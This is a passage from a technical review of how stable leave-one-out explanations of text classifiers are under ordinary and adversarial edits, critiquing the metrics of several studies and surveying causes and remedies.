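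| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, a 73% difference relative to the encoders' rate. Among the decoders, the rate fell from 0.149 for the two smallest models to 0.083 for the largest. An overlap of 0.61 means sharing roughly 3.8 of the top five words, and 0.87 means sharing about 4.7. The gap looks smaller by this measure.

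The rates hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the label stayed the same. They call this combination of stable labels and unstable explanations an "Inconsistency Paradox". Feng and colleagues had described the same pattern.

The kind of edit made an enormous difference. The table illustrates each kind with the hotel review:

| Edit | Example | Encoder flip rate | Decoder flip rate |
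|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring characters | The staff were freindly but the room was filthy | about 0.62 | about 0.14 |
| Delete characters | The staff wre friendly but the room was filthy | about 0.62 | about 0.14 |
| Delete words | The staff were friendly but room was filthy | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffle nearby words | The staff were friendly but room the was filthy | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Replace words with synonyms | The staff were friendly but the room was dirty | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |
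| Translate into German and back | The staff was friendly, but the room was dirty | about 0.03 | about 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues do not give flip rates for the two character edits. The figures here are averages for the pair, inferred from the overall rates of 0.470 and 0.125. These averages imply that the decoders' rate was 77% lower, but the paper gives 72% to 74%, so the published numbers are not fully consistent.

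Some of these edits are much heavier than ordinary typing errors. Deleting 5% of the characters at random damages about 23% of five-letter words, and deleting 20% damages about 67%. But the software rounds the number of edited words down, so at the 5% setting it leaves texts of fewer than 20 words unchanged. These include many SST-2 sentences, for which the experiment compares a text with itself.

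### Whether a flip means a different word

The formula for the flip rate compares the position of the most important word before and after an edit, although Zhang and colleagues describe the rate as how often the word itself changes. In the hotel review, "filthy" is the ninth word. Deleting "but" makes it the eighth, so the formula counts a flip even if "filthy" is still the most important word.

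This matters most for word deletion. Suppose the software deletes k of a text's n words at random, and the most important word is equally likely to be anywhere. It keeps its position only if it survives, which has probability (n − k)/n, and if all the deleted words come after it, which then has probability 1/(k + 1). So

$$P(\text{same position}) = \frac{n-k}{n(k+1)}$$

Texts in the three datasets are typically about 20, 40 and 230 words long. If a model's most important word changed only when the edit deleted it, the formula would give an average flip rate of 0.82 over those lengths and the three strengths. The encoders' reported rate for word deletion was 0.834, so that figure alone is not evidence that their explanations were unstable.

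The software might instead compare the words' spellings. That would solve the problem with deletion, but a typo in "filthy" or a synonym for it would then count as a flip. The table shows the flip rate each rule would give for a model that always relied on the same word, assuming that word has five letters and is no more likely to be edited than any other.

| Edit | Comparing positions | Comparing spellings |
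|---|---|---|
| Delete words | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Shuffle nearby words | 0.12 | 0 |
| Delete characters | 0, unless a space disappears | 0.44 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0 | 0.12 |

Neither rule explains all the results. Comparing positions can't easily produce the decoders' rate of 0.198 for word deletion, unless their top word is usually near the start of the text, and comparing spellings can't easily produce their rate of about 0.14 for character edits. The software could avoid both problems by tracking each word through the edit, but the paper describes no such step. Neither the paper nor its entry in the conference proceedings links to code that would show which method was used.

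The encoders' flip rate of 0.692 after shuffling is better evidence of instability. If shuffling moves only 5% to 20% of the words, as Zhang and colleagues describe, changes in position would account for about 0.12 of that rate.

The low rates for translation are the hardest to explain. Translating a 230-word review into German and back will usually add or drop at least one word before the most important word, which changes that word's position. *Back-Translated Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021), which used the same two languages, reports that translation changed sentences more than synonym replacement did. Yet the encoders' flip rates for both edits were about 0.03. Many of the edited copies may have been identical or nearly identical to the originals. Until someone checks this, the rates are weak evidence that explanations stay the same after paraphrasing.

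### Tied scores

Zhang and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word. This could make a very confident model look more stable than it is. Suppose a decoder gives a 230-word review a 0.99999 probability of being negative, and no single deletion changes the first four decimals. If the software receives only those four decimals, all 230 words score zero and the first word wins the tie. The first word would win again after almost any edit, so the flip rate would be close to zero. The top-five overlap would also be high, because the first five words would fill the list each time.

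Brom found ties like these with an API that rounded probabilities to two decimals. They would also explain how the decoders' flip rate for word deletion could be so low if the software compares positions.

Zhang and colleagues are concerned that very high confidence might produce the stability. To check this, they kept only the cases in which the label did not change, but a model can keep its label whether or not scores are tied. It would be more useful to report how many texts had ties, or to recompute the rankings from log-odds if the API returns enough decimals.

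### Encoders whose labels never changed

The encoder models' labels were surprisingly stable. Although Zhang and colleagues deleted up to a fifth of the words, they report that RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, so at most three of its 10,800 edited texts can have changed label. BERT also kept its label in 100.0% of cases on SST-2. Pham and colleagues, however, found that deleting a single word lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.5 points on the collection SST-2 is based on, so at least 3.5% of labels must have changed.

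A classifier that assigns almost every text the same label would produce this result. The paper names the two models only as BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and does not describe any fine-tuning or report the classifiers' accuracy. Without fine-tuning, their output would barely depend on the text, so the labels would almost never change and the word scores would be tiny differences that any edit could reorder.

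Zhang and colleagues may well have used properly trained classifiers and left out the details. They say that the encoders in their company's own application met its accuracy requirements. But they don't report accuracy on the unedited texts, which would settle the question, and without it the encoders' high flip rates are hard to interpret.

### Size, architecture and the comparison with LIME

The smallest decoder in the study has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. The decoders also work from a prompt instead of a trained classification layer. An earlier version of the paper attributed the decoders' advantage to their architecture. The July 2026 version says that the experiment cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, and that doing so would require smaller decoders or larger encoders.

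The decoders' flip rate falls from 0.149 at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 0.083 at 70 billion, which gives a rough idea of how much size could matter. If every tenfold reduction in size raised the rate by the same amount, a decoder as small as BERT would have a rate of about 0.27. If every tenfold reduction multiplied the rate by the same factor, it would be about 0.43, close to BERT's 0.475. Size could therefore explain between about a third and most of the gap between the decoders and BERT. However, the trend depends on only two models per family, and on SST-2 the two Qwen models had almost the same rate.

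The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. BERT's interval on IMDB, 0.574 to 0.607, is about as wide as it would be for 3,600 independent cases, but those cases are 18 edits of each of 200 texts. If all the edits of a text tended to flip together, the interval could be up to four times as wide. The difference between the encoder and decoder averages is large enough to hold even with intervals that wide.

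To test whether the instability was specific to leave-one-out, Zhang and colleagues also ran LIME on 180 BERT cases from SST-2. LIME's flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out on the same cases, and its top-five overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.549. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder architecture rather than the explanation method, but this doesn't follow because they did not run LIME on a decoder. Some of LIME's flips may also be due to its random sampling, which can change the top word between two runs on the same unedited text.

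The study shows a large difference between two groups of models on one measure but does not identify the cause. A company choosing a model would do better to repeat the test on its own texts, with software that tracks each word through the edit and counts ties. The company should also check which words the explanations highlight, because a method that always picked the first word would be perfectly stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation can be misleading.

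### Other tests with ordinary edits

Few other studies have measured how explanations respond to ordinary edits, and the ones from 2025 and 2026 mostly use different explanation methods.

The closest test of this is the GPT-2 experiment by Sengupta and colleagues, in which removal scores before and after duplication, paraphrasing or reordering had a rank correlation of 0.81 and a top-five overlap of 0.83. The explanations therefore seem fairly stable, but the test is easy because a question with most of the total score is likely to stay in first place. Their example prompt also has only five blocks, so its top five includes all of them.

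In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym. Their stability score for BERT on the SST-2 test texts fell from 0.110 to 0.095, on a scale where 1 means identical explanations. But the score compares different texts with the same label, such as two positive reviews, rather than a text and its edited version. Different words can make two reviews positive, so a low score doesn't show that either explanation is unstable.

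Paraphrasing had a larger effect in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), which studies conversations where a language model behaves unsafely. It uses a trained detector, rather than occlusion, to score how much each turn contributed to the failure. In conversations where annotators had marked no evidence of a failure, paraphrasing the user's turns barely changed the detector's rate of false attributions, from 26.6% to 27.0%. But the ranking of the turns changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.419 between their scores before and after.

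Explanations based on a model's internal features seem more stable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared five differently worded prompts that called for the same answer. The token on which a feature was most active matched across wordings 85% to 98% of the time. This result covers features that appear in more than one explanation, and it provides little evidence about whether removing a particular word would have the same effect in each version.

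*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses the most realistic typing errors. It changed 5% of the words in each text by substituting a synonym or altering one character. It reports that the explanations stayed close to the originals, but they consist of general concepts rather than words, and a concept can stay the same when the wording changes.

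No published study appears to have measured how leave-one-out explanations change when formatting, such as line breaks or capital letters, is altered or when the instructions in a classification prompt are reworded. The newest models with published leave-one-out results for any kind of ordinary edit are Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024.

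## How explanations change under edits chosen to disturb them

Testing random edits shows how often an explanation changes. A worst-case test instead searches for the edit that changes the explanation most while barely moving the prediction. The two tests can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose a text has 1,000 possible small edits and only one changes its explanation drastically. Trying 18 edits at random would have a 1.8% chance of finding that edit, but a good search would nearly always find it.

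According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published the first of these tests, which used images. They changed an image in small steps, each in the direction that altered the explanation most. Words can't change in small steps, so tests on text swap whole words and recompute the explanation after each swap.

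### Searching through synonyms

The only published worst-case test of leave-one-out scores for text appears to be by Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They replace each removed word with a zero vector. Write m(x) for the ranking of the words in text x by importance, f for the model's probability for its original label, and D for the difference between two rankings. The search looks for the edited text

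$$\arg\max_{\tilde{x}}\ D\bigl(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |f(x) - f(\tilde{x})| \le \tau, \quad \|x-\tilde{x}\|_0 \le k$$

The first limit, τ, is the largest change allowed in the model's probability, which is 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for a bidirectional LSTM. The second, k, is the largest number of words the search may replace, which is four. Trying every combination would take too long, so Yin and colleagues use a greedy search:

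1. Rank the words of the original text by importance.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, try each of its synonyms, and keep the one that changes the ranking most.
3. Do the same for the next word, and stop after four replacements or when the probability has moved too far.
4. Compare the final ranking with the original one.

If every word in a 20-word text had 15 synonyms, there would be about 245 million ways to replace four of them. The greedy search would try about 60 edited texts, so it can easily miss the worst one and report a score higher than the true worst case. Including the one for the original text, the search requires 61 leave-one-out explanations, which take 1,281 model calls for a 20-word text and 14,091 for a 230-word text.

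The limit on the probability does not directly restrict leave-one-out rankings, because the order of the words depends only on the outputs for the occluded texts, which the search is allowed to change by any amount.

In one occlusion example, BERT classified a news item about Venezuela. The search replaced "could produce turmoil in world oil market" with "could produce disorder in planet oil trade". The model's probability changed by 0.08, and the correlation between the explanation's rankings before and after the edit was 0.689.

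Some of the substitutions produce odd English, such as "planet oil trade", and others change the meaning. The search chooses synonyms from nearby word vectors after filtering out antonyms, and it replaced "general motors" with "comprehensive motors" and "billion" with "trillion". In two of the printed examples for BERT, neither of them for occlusion, the probability changed by 0.12 and 0.15, more than the limit of 0.1. An explanation that shifts after such edits may reflect a real change in the text.

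### What the rank correlation measures

Yin and colleagues compare the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If a text has n words and d_i is the number of places word i moves, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the top word of a five-word text falls to last place and the rest move up one, the squared changes in rank add up to 16 + 4 = 20 and the correlation is 0.

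Rank correlation gives every place in the ranking equal weight, which is a poor fit for leave-one-out because most words in a text have scores near zero. In a 20-word text, swapping the top two words gives a correlation of 0.998, although a user who sees only the top word would get a different explanation. Reversing the order of the ten least important words lowers the correlation to 0.75, although nobody looking at the highlights would notice. The correlation is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the highlighted words changed.

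The lowest stability score to expect is below zero. Yin and colleagues included a method that gives words random scores, and its stability was negative. Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the search picks the least similar of many. For 35-word texts, the lowest of 50 random correlations would typically be about −0.38, close to the −0.392 they found on AG News, where texts average 35.5 words.

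### Stability of occlusion and other methods

The experiments used 200 texts from each of three datasets, and the scores are averages over three training runs. The Yelp reviews average 120 words, and the AG News task was to tell world news from business news. A higher score means a more stable explanation.

| Stability | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: Yelp | BERT: AG News | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: Yelp | LSTM: AG News |
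|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.563 | 0.137 | 0.292 |
| Plain gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.887 | 0.812 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.773 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.849 | 0.815 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | −0.316 | −0.242 | −0.378 |

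The plain gradient here is the length of each word's gradient vector, so it has no sign. With BERT, occlusion was less stable than plain and integrated gradients but more stable than LIME and gradient times input. Occlusion was about 0.15 more stable with the LSTM than with BERT on all three datasets, even though the search was allowed to move the LSTM's probability twice as far as BERT's. A method's stability score for one model therefore can't be carried over to another.

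LIME's very low scores are probably due in part to its random sampling, a source of noise that occlusion doesn't have. Yin and colleagues limited LIME to 800 altered copies per text, which is few for a 120-word review. The search then tends to pick whichever edit happened to coincide with an unlucky sample.

### Stable explanations that miss the important words

Yin and colleagues also measured each method's comprehensiveness. They averaged it over removals of 10% to 50% of the text, replacing the removed words with padding tokens.

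| Comprehensiveness | BERT: SST-2 | BERT: Yelp | BERT: AG News | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: Yelp | LSTM: AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.513 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.591 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 0.061 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.081 | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.345 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.039 | 0.162 | 0.035 | 0.062 |

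With BERT, occlusion clearly beat plain gradients on SST-2 and Yelp but fell slightly behind on AG News. LIME had the best comprehensiveness of these methods on all three tasks, despite its poor stability.

The most striking results are the LSTM's on AG News, where plain gradients had a stability of 0.812, yet removing the words they ranked highest lowered the model's confidence no more than removing random words. Part of the reason may be that unsigned scores rank words that count against the label alongside words that support it, and removing both kinds together can leave the confidence unchanged. Someone choosing an explanation method by stability alone would still prefer plain gradients to occlusion here.

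Gradient times input was close to random for BERT on SST-2 and AG News, though not for the LSTM. It gave almost the same score to every word in the text "A very funny movie." Yin and colleagues suspect that the gradients are close to zero because the model is already very confident, and that positive and negative parts then cancel in the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector. Plain gradients still separate the words because they are scored by the gradient's length, where parts can't cancel.

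They proposed their own method, VaPGD, which takes 50 small steps that lower the model's confidence and scores each word by how far its vector has moved. It was the most stable method in every comparison, but with BERT it was only slightly ahead of plain gradients, scoring 0.853, 0.832 and 0.869. It also did best on another test they introduced, sensitivity, which finds the smallest change to the top words' vectors that flips the prediction. The test follows gradients to find this change, much as VaPGD does, so it may favour gradient methods as removal tests favour occlusion.

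### TextExplanationFooler

Two better-known attacks were not tested on leave-one-out, although both use occlusion as part of the attack. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, masks each word in turn to find which one changes the explanation most. Starting with that word, it tries up to 15 synonyms of the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. It may replace up to 40% of the words and does not limit how far the predicted probability moves.

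In tests on five datasets and six kinds of model, including BERT and RoBERTa, word substitutions chosen to disturb the explanation lowered the correlation between the original and new word scores more than random synonyms did in every case. In one news item about an air base in Romania, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. But one of the substitutions replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different person.

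Ivankay and colleagues also tested separately how the attack chooses which words to replace and which synonyms to use. Searching only for the synonyms, with the words picked at random, worked almost as well as the full attack. When they instead searched only for the words and picked the synonyms at random, the attack worked only slightly better than choosing both at random. Most synonyms therefore did little damage even in the most vulnerable positions, and the attack succeeded by finding the ones that did more.

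The attack also worked, though less strongly, on models and explanation methods other than those used in its search. Even a fixed list of common replacements, such as "decent" for "good", disturbed explanations more than random synonyms did. Edits designed for gradient explanations might therefore disturb leave-one-out scores too, but the experiment did not include leave-one-out scores.

A successor tests the same three explanation methods and tries to make the edits more natural. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, take replacements from a language model and divide the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the text:

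$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{d\bigl[A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\bigr]}{d_s(\tilde{s}, s)}$$

Here A(s) is the explanation of text s, d is the distance between two explanations, and d_s is the distance between two texts. A high value means a barely noticeable edit changed the explanation a lot. The older attack changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key", with a value of 1.1, while the new one changed it to "hit the delete key", with a value of 30. Dividing by the size of the edit addresses much of the complaint about unnatural substitutions, but nobody appears to have applied this measure to leave-one-out.

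### XAIFooler and the noise in LIME

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested the other attack, XAIFooler, only on LIME. They first measured how much LIME's explanations change without any edit to the text. When they varied the number of samples from 1,000 to 7,000, the explanations of long film reviews were on average only 71.5% similar to those from the default of 5,000. They criticise an earlier attack for using 500 samples, which makes LIME look more fragile than it is. The same criticism applies to LIME's scores in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

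XAIFooler also has stricter rules about which words it may edit. It leaves the top-ranked words alone, since replacing those would naturally change the explanation, and orders the others by how much the prediction changes when each is removed. The edited text must keep the predicted label and stay close to the original in meaning. In one example, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved the word "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh in the explanation of a diagnosis.

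For BERT on film reviews, the share of the top five words that stayed in the top five was:

| What changed | Share of the top five that stayed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, except LIME's random sample | 0.83 |
| Random words, replaced at random | 0.80 |
| Words chosen by XAIFooler | 0.72 |

Random edits changed LIME's explanations hardly more than rerunning LIME on the same text did. XAIFooler changed them more, but it still left an average of 3.6 of the top five words in place, compared with about 4.2 from rerunning alone. Worst-case results for any method that samples at random need to be compared with reruns on unchanged text.

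#### Counting a synonym as a different word

The measure used to compare two explanations can also exaggerate how much an attack changed them. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give the example of a patient's message in which an attack on LIME replaced "vomit" with "puked". "Vomit" had ranked third in the explanation, and "puked" took its place with almost the same weight. A measure that counts shared words treats this as one word lost and another gained.

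They attacked LIME explanations of messages about symptoms and counted an attack as successful if it brought the similarity between the original and new explanations down to 50%. When they measured similarity by the share of words in common, 98% of attacks succeeded. When they gave synonyms partial credit, only 8% did. They also tried rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. At the setting that favours the top words most, 24% of attacks succeeded with or without partial credit for synonyms. This problem affects Yin and colleagues' comparison less, because replacing one word with another keeps the text's length, so a ranking by position can match the new word to the one it replaced.

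### Whether the model or the method changed

When an edit changes an explanation, the model may have started to rely on different words, or the explanation method may have magnified a trivial difference. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to separate these two causes in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. They tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values, but not leave-one-out, on three kinds of model and four datasets.

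Tang and colleagues added random noise to the word vectors in one condition, which affects both the model and the explanation, and to the model's output probabilities in the other, which affects only the explanation. The explanation's rankings changed more as noise in the word vectors increased, but did not change at any level of noise in the probabilities. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

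Their formula suggests a simpler reason for the second result. It gives the noise one value per class, not one value for each altered copy of the text. If the software added the same amount ε to the label's probability every time and then divided by the same total c, a leave-one-out score would become

$$\frac{p + \varepsilon}{c} - \frac{p_i + \varepsilon}{c} = \frac{p - p_i}{c}$$

where p is the probability on the full text and p_i the probability without word i. The noise cancels and every score shrinks or grows by the same factor, so the order can't change while c is positive. The same holds for LIME and Shapley values. Separate noise for every copy would almost certainly have scrambled the rankings, because its standard deviation was between 0.5 and 1 and probabilities only run from 0 to 1.

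Tang and colleagues provide a second piece of evidence, which is sounder but narrower. They simulated the regression step in LIME for texts of 20 to 40 words and found that it would not greatly magnify small errors in the probabilities. Leave-one-out has no regression step, so the simulation can't settle the question for that method. Yin and colleagues concede that a low stability score in their own test could come from either the model or the method, and the dispute over which is responsible also affects how to interpret instability.

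### Large language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a worst-case test of leave-one-out on a large language model. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with random edits, so the lower flip rates they report for decoders don't show how those models would perform under a search for the most disruptive edits.

Recent work addresses related questions. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports edits that redirect the explanations of CLIP, a model that links images and text, without changing its predictions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares word substitutions found by search with random ones in GPT-2, but measures their effects on the model's outputs and internal representations, not on its explanations.

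The closest test with hostile text is in *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), which studies documents that an attacker plants in a search collection to make a language model give a false answer. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out scores, identified the planted documents with less than 70% accuracy, and ContextCite with less than 77%. The paper attributes this to their reliance on a single measure of each document's contribution. Repeated evidence may also be a reason, because removing one of several planted documents that make the same claim changes little. But the attacker aimed to change the answer, so these figures don't measure how much an edit can change an explanation while the answer stays the same.

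### What a low score means in everyday use

A low worst-case score shows that at least one disruptive edit exists, but not that users will often encounter one. The results for random synonyms in the attacks on gradients and LIME suggest that most synonym substitutions change explanations much less. A company that wants to know whether correcting a typo will change the highlighted reason needs a test with typical typos.

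The worst case matters when the person who writes the text gains from a misleading explanation. For example, a user might reword a post that a moderation system is likely to flag, so that the highlights fall on harmless words and a human reviewer overrules the decision. The user would need to see the explanations, or at least get the model's probabilities, to run the search directly. The transfer results for gradient methods suggest that running it on a similar model might be enough.

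A high score is also only limited evidence that explanations are stable. The greedy search may have missed a worse edit, and it only tried synonyms. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting or shuffling words changed explanations far more than replacing words with synonyms did, and no worst-case test of leave-one-out includes deletion or shuffling.

*How Perturbations Propagate* uses a control that would make such tests more informative. For each substitution that the search accepts, the paper also tries a random substitution at the same position. In tests of explanations, the random substitutions would show how much of the change comes from altering a sensitive word at all, and the difference between the effects of the searched and random substitutions would show how much an attacker gains by searching.

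## What causes the instability and what reduces it

An edit changes the top-ranked word when it shifts the model's outputs on the occluded texts enough to eliminate that word's lead over the others. Some causes of instability make the lead small, and others make the outputs shift a lot.

### When the top word cannot change

Let a be the top-ranked word and b any other word. The gap between their scores is

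$$\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus a})\bigr] - \bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus b})\bigr] = f(x_{\setminus b}) - f(x_{\setminus a})$$

The gap between the scores of the top word a and the runner-up b is the output without b minus the output without a, because the output on the full text cancels. Suppose an edit elsewhere in the text changes every occluded output by at most δ. The gap then shrinks by at most 2δ, which happens when the output without b falls by δ and the output without a rises by δ. The top word therefore stays the same if its lead over the runner-up was more than 2δ before the edit.

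For example, suppose the output is 0.60 without a and 0.63 without b, so a leads by 0.03. If δ is 0.01, the outputs can at worst become 0.61 and 0.62, and a still ranks above b. If δ is 0.02, they can at worst become 0.62 and 0.61, which would rank b above a. If the two outputs varied independently and at random, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, b would rank above a about 14% of the time.

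The guarantee covers only words in both versions of the text, so a newly inserted word could still rank first. The scores must also refer to the same label.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a related bound. For leave-one-out with a fixed replacement, it is

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{n}\,L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here φ is the list of n scores, x and x′ are the original and edited inputs as lists of numbers, and L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. L‖x − x′‖ corresponds to δ. Each score is a difference of two outputs, so it can change by up to twice that amount, and the factor √n comes from combining n scores. Bounding two scores separately would require a lead of 4δ, but they share a term that cancels when they are compared, so a lead of 2δ is enough.

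L is hard to compute for a real network, and Lin and colleagues say their bounds are often far too cautious. The bound also requires both inputs to have the same number of features, so it suits replacing a word with a synonym better than deleting one. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) gives similar guarantees for models whose output changes slowly between most, but not necessarily all, nearby inputs.

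Lin and colleagues find that leave-one-out is the least robust, by a second measure, of a family of methods that includes Shapley values. But in the worst case for leave-one-out, every score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

### Small leads and large shifts

Near-equal scores are the simplest cause, and a long text usually has more words that could overtake the leader.

When probabilities are saturated (close to 0 or 1), one word's lead over another shrinks. Suppose a model's log-odds for a label are 9 on the full text, 6 without word a and 8 without word b. Removing a lowers the log-odds by 3 and removing b lowers them by 1, so a leads by 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9999, 0.9975 and 0.9997, so the same lead is only about 0.002 in probability. An API that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 for all three. Switching to log-odds helps only if the software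 receives enough decimals to distinguish the two words' scores.

Interactions can shift the outputs by large amounts. Take the invented review "The film was dull, boring and badly acted", which a classifier labels negative:

| Word removed to compute a score | Original review | After an editor cuts "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "dull" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "badly" | 0.75 | 0.70 |

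In the original, "badly" ranks first with a score of 0.20, and "dull" scores 0.05. After the cut, "dull" ranks first with 0.35, and "badly" still scores 0.20. The cut changes the prediction by only 0.05, but it changes the output without "dull" by 0.35. In general, deleting word j reduces a's lead over b by a's interaction with j minus b's interaction with j. If both words interact with j equally, their order stays the same.

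A typing error can change how the tokenizer splits a word. "Filthy" might be one token with a score of 0.61, while "filhty" becomes three. If the model can still recognise the word from any two of the three pieces, removing one changes little, so each may score about 0.04, and "but", with 0.07, then has the highest score. Removing the three tokens together avoids this, but it doesn't help if the model no longer recognises the misspelt word, because the word then no longer contributes to the prediction. Extra tokens also shift the positions of all later tokens, which can slightly change the output on every occluded text.

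Occluded texts that are unlike the training data also make explanations less stable, because the model's output on them depends partly on the random seed and other things not learned from data. An edit that does not change the model's output on the full text may therefore change its output once a word is removed.

Sampling noise can change an explanation even when the text stays the same, which is why *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design. Leave-one-out scores also become noisy if the user has to estimate probabilities by running the model repeatedly. With 288 runs per text and probabilities near 0.9, a word whose true score is 0.03 higher than another's would rank below it about 12% of the time.

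### Whether an unstable explanation is a wrong one

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. When they added random noise to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and some from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically.

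Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reply in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model may have changed what it relied on. An unchanged label is weak evidence against this, because with two labels even a model that answered at random would repeat its answer half the time.

To show that this can happen, they built a model in which one part selects about 20% of the words in a film review and the other classifies the review from those words alone, so the words used in the decision are known. They then searched for synonym substitutions that kept the label but changed the selection. After edits to 10% of the words, 31.8% of the SST-2 texts had a version in which the model used none of the words it had originally used, even counting synonyms as the same word. This rose to 50.5% after edits to 20% of the words.

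This experiment shows that an edit can change the words a model uses as evidence without changing its label, but it doesn't show how often ordinary edits do this. The edits came from a search for the worst cases, and a model that has to select a fifth of the words may change its evidence more easily than a classifier that can use all of them.

Feng and colleagues also blame the model in their "Broncos" example, but that example concerns an explanation's accuracy rather than its stability.

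Stability can't be the only standard for an explanation. An explanation that gives every word a score of zero never changes but is useless, as Lin and colleagues note about their own bounds. A stable explanation can also miss a change in the model's reasons. If a guest writes "the room was filthy and the lift was broken" and then corrects "filthy" to "fine", the model may still label the review negative because of the lift. An explanation that kept highlighting the description of the room would then be wrong, even though it was stable.

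The dispute over leave-one-out is narrower than the one over LIME. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two model outputs, so if the model's output doesn't vary between runs, the score changes only when those outputs do. The explanation is misleading when the outputs on the occluded texts have little to do with how the model reached its prediction. Ju and colleagues describe an extreme case, adapted from an attack on LIME and SHAP. A developer builds a classifier that detects texts with a missing word and passes them to an unrelated model, so the scores describe that other model.

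An auditor can often find out why an edit changed the explanation by making a few extra calls to the model. Two calls are enough to remove the original top five words together from both versions of the text. If the model's confidence falls by about the same amount each time, the model still depends on those words as a group, and the edit has mostly redistributed the importance scores among them. The auditor can also repeat both explanations, replacing words instead of deleting them, which doubles the number of calls. If the top word changes under deletion but not under replacement, unfamiliar text is a likely cause.

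Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right standard for an explanation depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced it, including unstable influences. Someone using the model to learn about its subject needs the influences that persist, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. An auditor who finds that correcting a typo changes the explanation for a decision is closer to the person debugging. If the model really did use different evidence after the correction, a more stable explanation would hide the problem.

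### Remedies and their costs

Ordinary leave-one-out takes 21 model calls to explain a 20-word text. The table lists how many calls each remedy needs for a text of this length, and the evidence that it makes explanations more stable.

| Remedy | Calls | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the text and 15 edited copies | 336 | Proof for averaged gradients and a form of LIME |
| Score five phrases instead of 20 words | 6 | Reasoning from the formula |
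| Report near-ties | 21 | Reasoning from the formula; the scores stay the same |
| Train with weight decay | 21 | Experiments with occlusion, on images and tabular data |
| Train on occluded texts | 21 | Indirect, from accuracy on occluded texts |
| Entropy fine-tuning | 21 | Indirect, from tests with shortened texts |
| Average over 64 random masks | 1,344 | Proof about the label, not the scores |

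Of the experiments behind these remedies, only the one on weight decay measured how occlusion scores change after an edit.

#### Averaging, phrases and ties

If different edits moved the outputs independently, averaging a word's scores over 16 versions of the text would cut the typical movement to a quarter. To compute the average, the software has to match each word to its counterpart in every version. Averaging can also hide a real difference. For example, "dull" has a low score in versions of the film review that keep "boring" and a high score in versions that lose it.

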